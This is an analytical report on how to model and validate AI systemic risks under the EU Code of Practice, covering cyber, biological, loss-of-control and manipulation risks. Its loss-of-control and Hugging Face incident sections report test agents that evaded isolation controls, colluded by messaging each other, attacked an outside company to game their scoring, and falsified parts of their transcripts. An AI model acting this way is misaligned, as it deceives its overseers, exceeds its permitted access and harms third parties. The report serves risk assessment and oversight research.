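Success probabilities can also leave out some of the help AI provides. Murray and colleagues describe an alternative by Rodriguez and colleagues, who look for steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources and measure how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps. If AI halves the work at such a step, the success rate may stay the same while the attacker gains time for more attempts.

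All three measures together would reduce expected harm to €13.5 million, less than the baseline. But this calculation assumes they work independently. If the first two both rely on the AI model refusing dangerous requests, an attacker who finds one way past its safeguards may defeat both. Two measures that each fail 10% of the time would both fail 1% of the time if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if every attack that defeated one also defeated the other.

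## Modelling biological, loss-of-control and manipulation risks

Cyber risk modellers can draw on records of past attacks and on the steps listed in MITRE ATT&CK, but modellers of the other three specified risks have no equivalent of either. Jackson and colleagues find that researchers have become good at writing scenarios for catastrophic AI risks but have few methods for estimating their probabilities. Their research agenda covers biological attacks and parts of loss of control, but not manipulation.

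### Biological attack

A biological attack at least has human attackers, so a modeller can adapt the structure used for cyber attacks. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does this for individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. State programmes, among other threats, need separate risk models. This one has six parameters:

1. the number of people with a given level of training
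2. the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory
3. the share who could carry out the rest of the attack before anyone stopped them
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimates the first four separately for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others. The "with AI" column below assumes that AI raises the graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 11% and helps them plan, and that nobody adds safeguards. Brackets show 90% ranges.

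| | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People capable of an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that graduates are less likely than specialists to try. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the share of non-specialists who would try, because an attack would seem more feasible. If that share stayed the same, the central values would give a risk of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Nearly half of the estimated increase therefore comes from an assumption about motives that laboratory trials cannot test.

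Intent is the hardest parameter to estimate. For the specialists, Righetti puts it at 0.3 attempts per million people per year, or about one attempt every 22 years. At that rate, there is a 41% chance of seeing no attempts in 20 years. If the true rate were ten times lower, the chance would be 91%, so 20 years without an attempt would do little to show which rate is right.

The death toll is also very uncertain. Righetti's sources mostly give averages of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but these fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. The baseline of 2,000 deaths a year probably understates the average, because multiplying the 0.15% chance by Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750. The 2,000 figure appears to be the median of a simulation with skewed results.

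Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the risk model and supplied their own values. Their median estimates were somewhat lower than Righetti's, with the annual risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. But they had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first, which may have anchored them. They also disagreed with each other, and for some parameters reviewers' 90% ranges didn't overlap.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) instead asked people for the overall risk directly. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, its panel of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised the estimate for 13 hypothetical levels of AI capability, and for some of these with safeguards in place. The experts' median answers included:

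| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several expert teams on a virology troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protected AI models and mandatory screening by companies that sell synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

FRI's 0.3% baseline includes whatever progress in AI the experts expected, so it isn't an estimate of the risk without AI. A forecaster who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% under some condition must think the condition has at most a 20% chance of being met. Most participants did expect that AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. FRI and the organisation SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025.

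Later forecasts did not move towards 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a later FRI survey of 77 forecasters and experts. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is rough because the two panels were different, but it is a reason not to treat a conditional forecast as a formula that turns a test score into a risk.

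FRI ran this survey before and after the respondents learned the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. The median respondent had expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 16%, though these groups were small. Of the 65 people who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents gave a median estimate of 0.7% for a future trial in which 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without, so a fivefold increase in laboratory success roughly doubled the estimated risk.

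These studies support an order of magnitude and a rough multiplier. They are too imprecise to distinguish 0.2% from 0.3%, since the middle half of estimates in the first survey ranged from 0.005% to 1%. The studies are also not fully independent, because Righetti also co-authored the first FRI study and the laboratory trial.

Better evidence from providers could narrow the estimates, but GovAI found that providers' results are hard to compare. One provider might compare novices who have AI with novices who have only the internet, while another compares its AI model's test score with experts' scores. Only the first result corresponds to a parameter in Righetti's model. Evaluations also focus on ordinary public release and cover trusted access programmes less consistently. These programmes give approved users access on different terms, which changes who can use the AI model and which safeguards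 apply, so a modeller can't assume that a result for the public version holds for them. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting biological uplift and a named response for each capability threshold.

Providers also need to show that their safeguards work, because the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% in the FRI study depends on effective safeguards. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers (automatic filters) that it had not noticed for eleven months. Anthropic raised its risk rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

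### Loss of control

In a loss-of-control scenario, the AI model itself takes the harmful action, so there is no population of attackers to count. A modeller also cannot treat a thousand copies of the model as a thousand independent actors, because they share the same weights and a dangerous tendency may be present in all of them or in none. Past rates cannot be used either, because no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe this way, and the 2026 incidents involving AI agents are a poor guide to how often a more capable model would cause one.

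The modeller can replace the number of attackers and their attempts with questions about the AI model and its surroundings:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{propensity}) \times P(\text{opportunity}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail}) \times \text{consequences}$$

Each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. Propensity is whether the AI model would take the harmful action in some circumstances. Opportunity is whether the model's work gives it the necessary access and whether it has the skill to use that access. The third term is the chance that neither people nor automatic controls stop the model in time, which STPA is suited to analysing. Consequences are the harm that follows.

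Propensity is the hardest of these to estimate, because ordinary testing can miss the most important kind. Suppose an AI model performs a million tasks a year, and each carries a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful action. The expected number of harmful actions is one a year, and enough testing would probably reveal the problem. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that training has given the model a hidden goal. If the goal would lead to 100 harmful actions a year, the expected number is again one, but a million harmless tasks may provide very little evidence of whether the goal exists.

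Anthropic has published several reports that assess this risk qualitatively. The first was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's AI models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, organises the case into numbered claims. It starts with what one would expect from earlier AI models and training incentives, then turns to tests of the current model's behaviour.

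Anthropic's August 2026 report makes the structure more formal. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Define the harm. An AI model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions, and this makes a later catastrophe more likely.
2. List the pathways. Anthropic names eight, which concern safety research, the development of later AI models, escape from human oversight, and decisions at other AI companies or in governments.
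3. Set aside what the list leaves out. Anthropic judges the risk from unlisted pathways to be low, and likewise the risk that someone deliberately makes an AI model misaligned (gives it aims its developer didn't intend).
4. Divide the remaining misalignment into types. It may be known already, unknown and present in most situations, or unknown and limited to particular situations.
5. Assess each type by how likely it is to exist, how much harm it would do if nobody stopped it, and how likely someone is to stop it.
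6. Give an overall rating in words.

Anthropic argues that known misalignment has low expected harm and that people would probably prevent it from causing a catastrophe. It is less confident that anyone would stop unknown misalignment that is present in most situations, so its argument depends on such misalignment being very unlikely to exist. To support this, Anthropic claims that current AI models are unlikely to be good at concealing it. If that is true, testers' failure to find such misalignment is good evidence that there is none.

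Some invented figures show how much depends on this claim. Suppose the prior probability of severe hidden misalignment is 5%. A clean test result lowers it to about 0.5% if the tests would reveal such misalignment 90% of the time, but only to 3.6% if they would reveal it 30% of the time. Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned AI models and found their behaviour easy to notice, which helps to estimate the detection rate. But misalignment that arises by accident may be less obvious.

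The same claim supports several other steps in the argument, so the "low" ratings aren't separate reasons for reassurance. If the claim is wrong, several of them could be too low at once.

The commentary on the August report says that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Unless each rating has a stated range, a reader can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

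Anthropic sought outside criticism from the start. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot report with access to unpublished material. But for many claims it had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and it warned that the process would not work if a developer tried to game it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

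METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is more critical. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from AI models automating research was very low. The risk may still be very low, but a regulator couldn't rely on Anthropic's argument to show that. METR's reviews are valuable because outsiders can test whether a conclusion follows from the evidence even when nobody can calculate a probability.

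### Harmful manipulation

Manipulation has the strongest experimental evidence of the three risks but the least complete risk model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position before and after discussing it with an AI model or a person who argued for it. A control group had a neutral chat instead.

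In the first two experiments, AI shifted opinions by about 14 percentage points more than the neutral chat. Elite debaters shifted them by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Coaching with the AI system that had outperformed them did not significantly improve their results. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

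The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, the restricted version about 12, and the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group was. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up. A modeller can use these findings to compare safeguards. Limiting message length and speed would reduce the effect, but a label saying "check the facts" might not.

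But changing someone's mind with accurate information isn't manipulation in the Code's sense, which involves the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour. The experiments measure an ability that a manipulator could use, and most of the pathway to large-scale harm remains unmodelled:

| Link | Evidence from the experiments | What a risk model still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Use | None | How many groups would run campaigns, and for what purpose |
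| Reach | Paid participants talked for a median of 14 minutes | How many people would do this unpaid |
| Opinion | Large immediate shifts on British policy issues | Effects of repeated conversations and of other settings |
| Duration | A shift of 12.9 points fell to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months | How fast the effect fades in between |
| Action | Small donations | Votes and other high-stakes decisions |
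| Competition | None | The net effect when rivals also use AI, or when AI replaces human campaigners |
| Collective harm | None | How much damage a given number of changed decisions causes |

The missing data on duration could matter a great deal in an election. If the effect faded at a steady rate, it would halve every three to four months, and most of the effect of a conversation held one month before the vote would remain on election day. If it faded mainly in the first week, little more than the final 1.9 points might remain. The donation effect was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

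Reach could matter even more. In a hypothetical election with 10 million voters, 2% of those who talk to a campaign's AI switch to its candidate. If the AI reaches 1% of voters, 2,000 people switch and the margin changes by 0.04 percentage points. If it reaches 20%, the margin changes by 0.8 points. If a rival campaign is equally successful, the net change may be zero. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure to online content varies far more than its persuasiveness.

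The last link, from changed votes to harm, is the hardest to estimate. Even a modeller who knew exactly how many votes had changed would have to decide how much harm a distorted election does, and whether the distortion counts as harm if the outcome stays the same. The modeller could use Touzet and colleagues' fault tree for a disinformation campaign to organise the earlier links, but not to make these judgements.

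### Where numerical estimates are defensible

The case for a numerical estimate is strongest for cyber offence, at least for common attacks. Recorded losses and victim counts constrain the baseline, so a provider can defend a damage estimate with a wide range. The same isn't true of an unprecedented attack on a power grid, which has little more relevant history than a biological attack.

A provider can justify a wide range for the annual probability of a biological attack, and a rough estimate of how much a given laboratory uplift would multiply that probability. It should report expected deaths separately, with and without the most extreme epidemics, because a few assumptions about those epidemics can dominate the total.

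For manipulation, the third risk, researchers have good measurements of the effect of one conversation, but any figure for harm to society would be mostly guesswork. They could replace several of the guesses with data, for example by measuring how many people willingly talk to a campaign's AI and how quickly the effects fade.

Loss of control comes last, although it may be the most dangerous of the four. A provider can still use numbers in its argument, such as how often its tests detect misalignment that researchers deliberately created. For the overall risk, a provider can defend a rating in words more easily than a percentage, if it defines the words and states what evidence would change the rating.

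## Validating and updating a risk model

Modellers usually validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what then happened. Insurers, for example, can check a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk modellers can't do this for catastrophes, because none has happened yet and the model is meant to help prevent one. Modellers could use near misses instead, but few good records of them exist.

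A period without a catastrophe proves surprisingly little. If events happen at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

After five years without an event, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 a year. Showing that the rate is below one event per thousand years would take 3,000 years without an event. Data from earlier years is also weak evidence about the newest AI models. If an AI model has been in use for six months without an event, that only rules out rates above six a year.

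These figures hold only if someone notices every event. If people notice only one in four, five years with no noticed events are compatible with a rate of up to 2.4 events a year.

Modellers therefore have to use partial checks. The weaker ones test whether a risk model makes sense, and the stronger ones compare part of it with facts its builders didn't have.

### Checks that need no new data

The simplest check is to review the model's structure and assumptions. A reviewer looks for missing routes to the harm, steps that don't follow from the previous ones, and evidence that measures something other than the parameter it is supposed to support.

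The reviewer can also try extreme values. For instance, if the AI model's effect is set to zero, the risk model should return exactly the baseline. Murray and colleagues calculated their ransomware baseline and their results with AI in different ways, so their published figures don't allow this comparison. Running both through the same simulation would fix this. A review is a good way to find such mistakes, but it can't show that a plausible number is correct.

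Jackson and colleagues suggest two further checks based on sensitivity analysis. If a large change in a parameter barely affects the result, an error in that parameter matters less. If the factors keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the inputs, the risk model is at least internally coherent.

The invented example used earlier to calculate uplift could easily fail the second check. The success rate accounted for 44% of the uplift and the number of attackers for 15%. If a second panel of experts expected the number of attackers to double instead of rising by a fifth, the number of attackers would account for 40% and the success rate for 31%, so the provider would have a different first priority.

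A risk model can pass both checks and still be wrong. The result may be insensitive to a parameter only because the modeller left out the way that parameter affects the risk. If every damage figure is ten times too high, the factors still have the same order of importance.

### Comparing independently built risk models

A stronger check is to have several teams model the same risk separately. Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping a collection of such models, known as an ensemble.

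Climate scientists and epidemiologists combine such models by Bayesian model averaging, which gives each one a weight according to how well it predicts. The combined estimate is

$$\hat H = \sum_k w_k H_k$$

where $H_k$ is the harm that risk model $k$ predicts and $w_k$ is the probability that $k$ is the right one. Suppose one risk model predicts 10 successful attacks per quarter and €20 million of harm per year, and another predicts 20 attacks and €100 million. With equal weights, the combined estimate is €60 million. If 18 attacks then happen, that count is about 12 times as likely under the second risk model as under the first (assuming that attacks occur at random around the predicted average). The second one's weight rises to 92%, and the combined estimate to €94 million.

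In weather forecasting, this method has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than a simple collection of forecasts. Weather forecasters can check their weights against new outcomes every day, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, the weights remain a matter of opinion. Modellers can adjust them using counts of ordinary attacks, though a risk model that predicts ordinary attacks well may still be wrong about catastrophic ones.

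An average can also hide what the risk models agree on. In this invented comparison, they differ by a factor of eight on the total harm:

| Measure | Expected harm, risk model 1 | Expected harm, risk model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | €50m | €400m |
| The AI model refuses to help with one step | €40m | €340m |
| The provider blocks automated attacks | €34m | €250m |
| Victims keep better backups | €25m | €190m |

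Both put backups first, automated attacks second and refusals third. Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than accuracy does.

But the ranking isn't enough to decide whether to release the AI model. If the limit for acceptable harm is €100 million, the first risk model puts the harm within the limit without any of these measures, while the second puts it above the limit even with the best of them. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest cautious, upper-bound estimates for enforcing thresholds, and accept rougher ones for choosing between safeguards.

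### Trials, backtests and replication

Modellers can test some parameters directly, even when they can't test the whole risk model. Jackson and colleagues propose doing this with randomised trials, such as studies of how much an AI model helps novice hackers. The modellers should write down their estimate first, compare it with the trial's result, and only then put the result into the risk model. If they put it in first, they will be comparing the result with an estimate already based on it, so agreement between the two won't validate the estimate.

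Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial showed that the median forecast of the success rate with AI was about five times too high, so a risk model that used that forecast would have been far off. But the trial couldn't test how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die, so a risk model with this one parameter corrected may still be wrong about the rest.

Backtesting can cover more of the risk model at once. Modellers choose a past date, use only information from before it to predict what happened next, and compare their predictions with the actual events. This works best for frequent, smaller harms such as ransomware, though Jackson and colleagues warn that inconsistent damage figures make the comparison difficult even for these. Records also rarely show whether attackers used AI, so a backtest can confirm the predicted number of attacks without confirming the estimated uplift.

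A very vague risk model will pass almost any backtest. Murray and colleagues' range for ransomware damage with the AI available in October 2025 was so wide that few outcomes would have contradicted it. A fair test has to score how narrow a range is as well as whether it contains the actual outcome.

Rare, large losses may be missing from the record used for a backtest. In the earlier example, where 1% of attacks caused two thirds of the expected harm, a record of 50 attacks would have a 61% chance of containing none of that 1%. A risk model that left these attacks out would then score better in the backtest than one that included them.

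Independent replication means a new team rebuilds the risk model from the same scenario, with its own experts and without seeing the original values. Rerunning the original code only shows that the arithmetic is repeatable. A single panel's result may depend heavily on who took part, as the two expert groups in the malware workshop showed. Replication is most convincing when the new team also tests the risk model on data that neither team has used.

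### The nuclear record

Nuclear engineers have had half a century to compare an early risk model with events. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 analysed two American plants and estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's methods but found that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The group could not say whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low.

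Part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania the following year. Cores also melted at Chernobyl in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. Commercial reactors worldwide have now operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's rate implies about one melt. If that rate were correct everywhere, the chance of five or more melts would be about 0.4%. But a single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. Counting them as one accident leaves three accidents, and the chance of three or more is about 8%.

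Neither calculation is quite fair, because the study didn't cover reactors like the one at Chernobyl. The United States has had one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and the chance of at least one was 22% at the rate the study estimated. The record suggests that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors, but doesn't refute it for American ones.

The study identified the causes of accidents better than it estimated their overall probability. It had drawn attention to small leaks and operator errors when regulators were more concerned about large pipe breaks, and the accident at Three Mile Island involved both a small leak and operator errors. This supports using a risk model to find weak points before anyone can confirm its estimate of overall probability. AI risk modellers have a harder task, though, because providers replace their AI models within months, while reactors of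 one design may run for decades.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and no human directed their actions. The model mainly responsible was an internal-only research model that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards.

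METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

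The incident contradicts several assumptions in earlier cyber risk models:

- **The attacker is human.** All nine of Murray and colleagues' scenarios have human attackers, from amateurs to state agencies.
- **The danger begins with release.** A scenario that counts attacks in the 12 months after an AI model's release would miss this one, because OpenAI never planned to release the model.
- **The motive follows from the type of attacker and attack.** Murray and colleagues dropped intent as a separate dimension for this reason. But these agents wanted a passing score, and a list of criminal or political motives would not have included that.
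- **Each attempt stands alone.** The usual formula gives every attempt the same chance of success. The agents shared what they learned, and METR found that they achieved things together that they could not have achieved separately. A test of one isolated agent would have underestimated the group.
- **Evaluations only measure risk.** Here the evaluation itself led to harm. OpenAI found that its AI models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident came from those 198. The choice of test tasks was therefore a risk factor.

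The loss-of-control formula from the previous section fits much better. The agents had a propensity to cheat and an opportunity to reach outside systems, and the safeguards failed to stop them in time. The Code had listed "colluding" with other AI models or systems as a possible source of systemic risk a year earlier, but the cyber scenarios didn't include it.

Murray and colleagues set out to model misuse by people, so an attack by unsupervised agents doesn't show that they misjudged ransomware or that the cyber estimates were all wrong. They did argue that novel scenarios would probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months, and one happened within a year. They may still have been right in terms of damage, since OpenAI reported that the agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face.

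A single incident can still change a probability estimate a great deal. Suppose a modeller initially thought there was a 90% chance that the yearly probability of such an incident was 1%, and a 10% chance that it was 20%. If one incident occurs in the first year, the chance that the 20% figure is right rises from 10% to 69%. The modeller's estimate of the probability of an incident in the following year rises from about 3% to 14%.

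Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta said afterwards that their AI models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. Their disclosures make it harder to dismiss the incident as peculiar to OpenAI. They don't show that such incidents became more common in July, because companies may just have started looking for them.

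### A register of assumptions

A modeller could have changed all of these assumptions on paper in an afternoon, if anyone had written them down and kept checking them. Jackson and colleagues recommend a system that records each assumption together with its evidence and how confident the modellers are in it. An extract might look like this, continuing the invented example with 60 attackers:

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Reason to revise |
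|---|---|---|---|
| 60 groups attack each year | Incident records, expert estimates | Low | Signs of 90 or more active groups |
| The AI model refuses to help with step 2 | Red-teaming before release | Medium | A new way past the safeguards |
| Only people start attacks | Past incidents | Low | An attack that nobody directed |
| Agents under test can't reach outside systems | Tests of the isolation controls | Medium | Any unexplained outside connection |

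The modeller can calculate some triggers from the risk model. With 60 attackers, expected harm in the example was €50.8 million. If nothing else changed, it would reach a limit of €100 million at about 118 attackers. A trigger at 90 attackers gives the provider time to respond before that happens.

A register is useful only if somebody acts on it. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, the security team opened an incident. It blocked a known weakness and later rebuilt the affected system, and the cyber evaluations resumed. But the leaders responsible for the response did not know how significant the agents' communication was, and the company did not revise its assumption that the agents were isolated. Within days, the agents were communicating again. Axios reported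 that OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Each assumption therefore needs a named person who receives the relevant warnings and has the authority to stop the work. In OpenAI's case, that person would have needed reports from the research team as well as the security team.

The provider also has to test its warning systems on something other than the last incident. After the attack, OpenAI adjusted its monitoring to recognise the behaviours involved, then searched its records and found that some of those behaviours had become more frequent during training. This helps explain what happened, but a monitor tuned with hindsight will do well on the incident it was tuned for and may miss the next one.

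### Monitoring and updates under the Code

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most risk management standards treat monitoring and review as accompanying every stage of the work. The Code does the same for AI models on the market. For Measure 3.5, the Future of Life Institute copy of the Code suggests methods such as rewards for reporting flaws, searches of online forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and privacy-preserving analysis of usage records.

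According to CADE, the AI Office explained at the July 2026 Signatory Taskforce meeting how usage data can contribute to systemic risk assessments. A provider could use the data to update the number of attempted attacks in a risk model, for example by counting accounts that ask for help with attacks. The count would leave out attackers who use another company's AI model or one they have downloaded.

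Under the Code, post-market monitoring starts only when a provider places an AI model on the market, so it would not have covered OpenAI's internal research model. The Code's lighter tests apply during development, but a provider that wants to catch incidents like the one in July has to monitor its internal models as closely as its public ones.

Measure 7.6 governs updates to the Model Report, the document in which a provider justifies to the AI Office that the risk is acceptable. The provider must update it when there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The Code gives five examples:

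1. One of the conditions under which the provider said its justification would no longer hold has come about.
2. The AI model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training or new tools.
3. People use the AI model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved this AI model or a similar one.
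5. New developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate, for instance because an evaluation turns out to be a poor guide to real behaviour.

The fourth example means that providers must also learn from their competitors' incidents. After OpenAI's report, any provider with a comparable AI model had reason to check whether its own assessment relied on the same assumptions.

If the provider makes the change deliberately, such as by adding a new tool, it must complete the full risk assessment and the update before the changed AI model goes on the market. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time". For its most capable AI models, the provider must also send an updated report at least every six months. It may skip this if the AI model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the AI model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. Every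 update must include a log of what changed and why.

This combination of triggers and deadlines is sensible. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop did not agree on how often to update risk models, but generally thought that new evidence should be the main reason to update, and that a fixed calendar alone would sometimes be too slow and sometimes wasteful. The combination's weakness is that providers decide for themselves what is "material". They can limit their own discretion by copying the triggers from their register into the Model Report. The Code already requires the report to list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and there are grounds for an update if one of them occurs.

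After a serious incident, the provider must also analyse its root cause and report relevant patterns, including data on near misses. Under the Code, these investigations should inform the risk assessment. Over time, they could supply some of the missing data for backtesting.

### Who should validate

The people who build a risk model can explain it best, but they are also the least likely to notice what they have overlooked. If they work for the provider, they may also be pressured to keep the estimate below the limit. Jackson and colleagues' workshop participants thought that an organisation that advises a developer should not later audit that developer's work. Some suggested that providers build the basic risk models and that outside evaluators then use their own information to challenge or extend them.

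The Code separates these roles inside the company. In the arrangement it treats as sufficient, senior managers in areas such as research or product development own the risks. Another executive, who must not run those areas, monitors how the managers handle the risks. A third party, such as the head of internal audit, reports to the board on whether the whole process is adequate. The Code requires outside assurance only "as appropriate", so a provider may need independent evaluators to test its AI model without needing anyone outside the company to check the risk model that uses the results.

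METR's investigation shows that independence also depends on who sets the scope. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which METR valued at about $400,000. Its three investigators spent six days at the company. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned remedies.

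METR says that it stands by its conclusions and that OpenAI was very forthcoming. It also says that the danger of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions in drafting the report. The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified parts of the record. An auditor who receives only the provider's logs may therefore need a separate way to check them.

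METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. These would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would reliably address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

An auditor validating a risk model needs similar freedom to decide which parts to test, and should receive the register, the calculations and each expert's individual answers. Jackson and colleagues' participants favoured giving trusted technical bodies more detail about sensitive material than the public gets. Jackson and colleagues also list random assignment of auditors as a way to reduce conflicts of interest, since an auditor the provider didn't choose has less reason to please it.

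## Which methods count as state of the art

Besides checking parameters, an auditor has to decide whether the provider's method meets Measure 3.3 of the Code, which requires risk modelling methods that are at least state of the art. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute copy of the Code defines this as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever providers of the most advanced AI models accept at the time as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks. A provider therefore can't defend its risk model just by showing that its competitors do the same. METR (2025) interprets the same phrase in Commitment 1, which covers providers' safety frameworks, as requiring providers to meet and exceed best practice.

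The Code's first recital says that signatories will often have to meet this standard, but that a simpler method is enough if it can rule out systemic risk conclusively. A provider might invoke this exception for a small AI model that fails even the easiest hacking tasks when skilled testers give it good tools and many attempts. But Measure 3.3 itself contains no exception, and the Code doesn't say how sure a provider must be. In the earlier example of updating on a test result, the model's failure lowered the probability of a dangerous capability from 20% to about 3%, which is reassuring but not conclusive. Providers of the most capable AI models should assume that the exception doesn't cover them.

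### No agreed best method

The standard is hard to apply to AI risk modelling because experts disagree about which methods lead the field. The two leading proposals, scenario chains and Bayesian threshold networks, are used to answer different questions. Jackson and colleagues trace the field to five research traditions and consider none of them sufficient by itself. Nuclear and aerospace engineers have better-tested methods, but these depend on listing in advance how a system might fail, which is rarely possible for a general-purpose AI model.

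The Code doesn't specify whether "forefront" means the newest method or the most reliable one. Suppose one provider uses simulated experts to estimate 200 parameters and runs the calculation 100,000 times, while another draws a fault tree and asks six human specialists about its ten basic causes. The first method is newer, but the second may be more accurate, and a regulator could follow it more easily.

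Read literally, the definition would also mean that once every provider had adopted the best available method, using it would no longer be enough, even if nobody had invented a better one, because it would have become best practice. A sensible regulator wouldn't read it that way, since the Code calls for interpretation in light of its purpose.

Elsewhere in EU policy on AI, "state of the art" is a less demanding term than in the Code. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes the Commission's request to the European standards bodies, in which the Commission describes the state of the art as accepted good practice that need not include research at an experimental stage. Much of AI risk modelling would be too experimental to count under that definition, but could set the standard under the Code's. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023)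 criticised a draft of the request as vague to the point of circularity, because it was unclear whether technical standards should follow the state of the art or determine it.

International standards are of limited use for now. Under the Code's recitals, signatories may be able to rely on them where they cover the Code's provisions, but Ziosi and colleagues find that existing AI risk management standards mainly address systems built for narrow tasks.

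### Deciding by procedure

Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, propose a procedure for deciding which methods count as state of the art. They argue that if the state of the art must go beyond what providers accept, the wider community of experts, including academics and civil society groups, has to establish it, because acceptance by providers can't do so.

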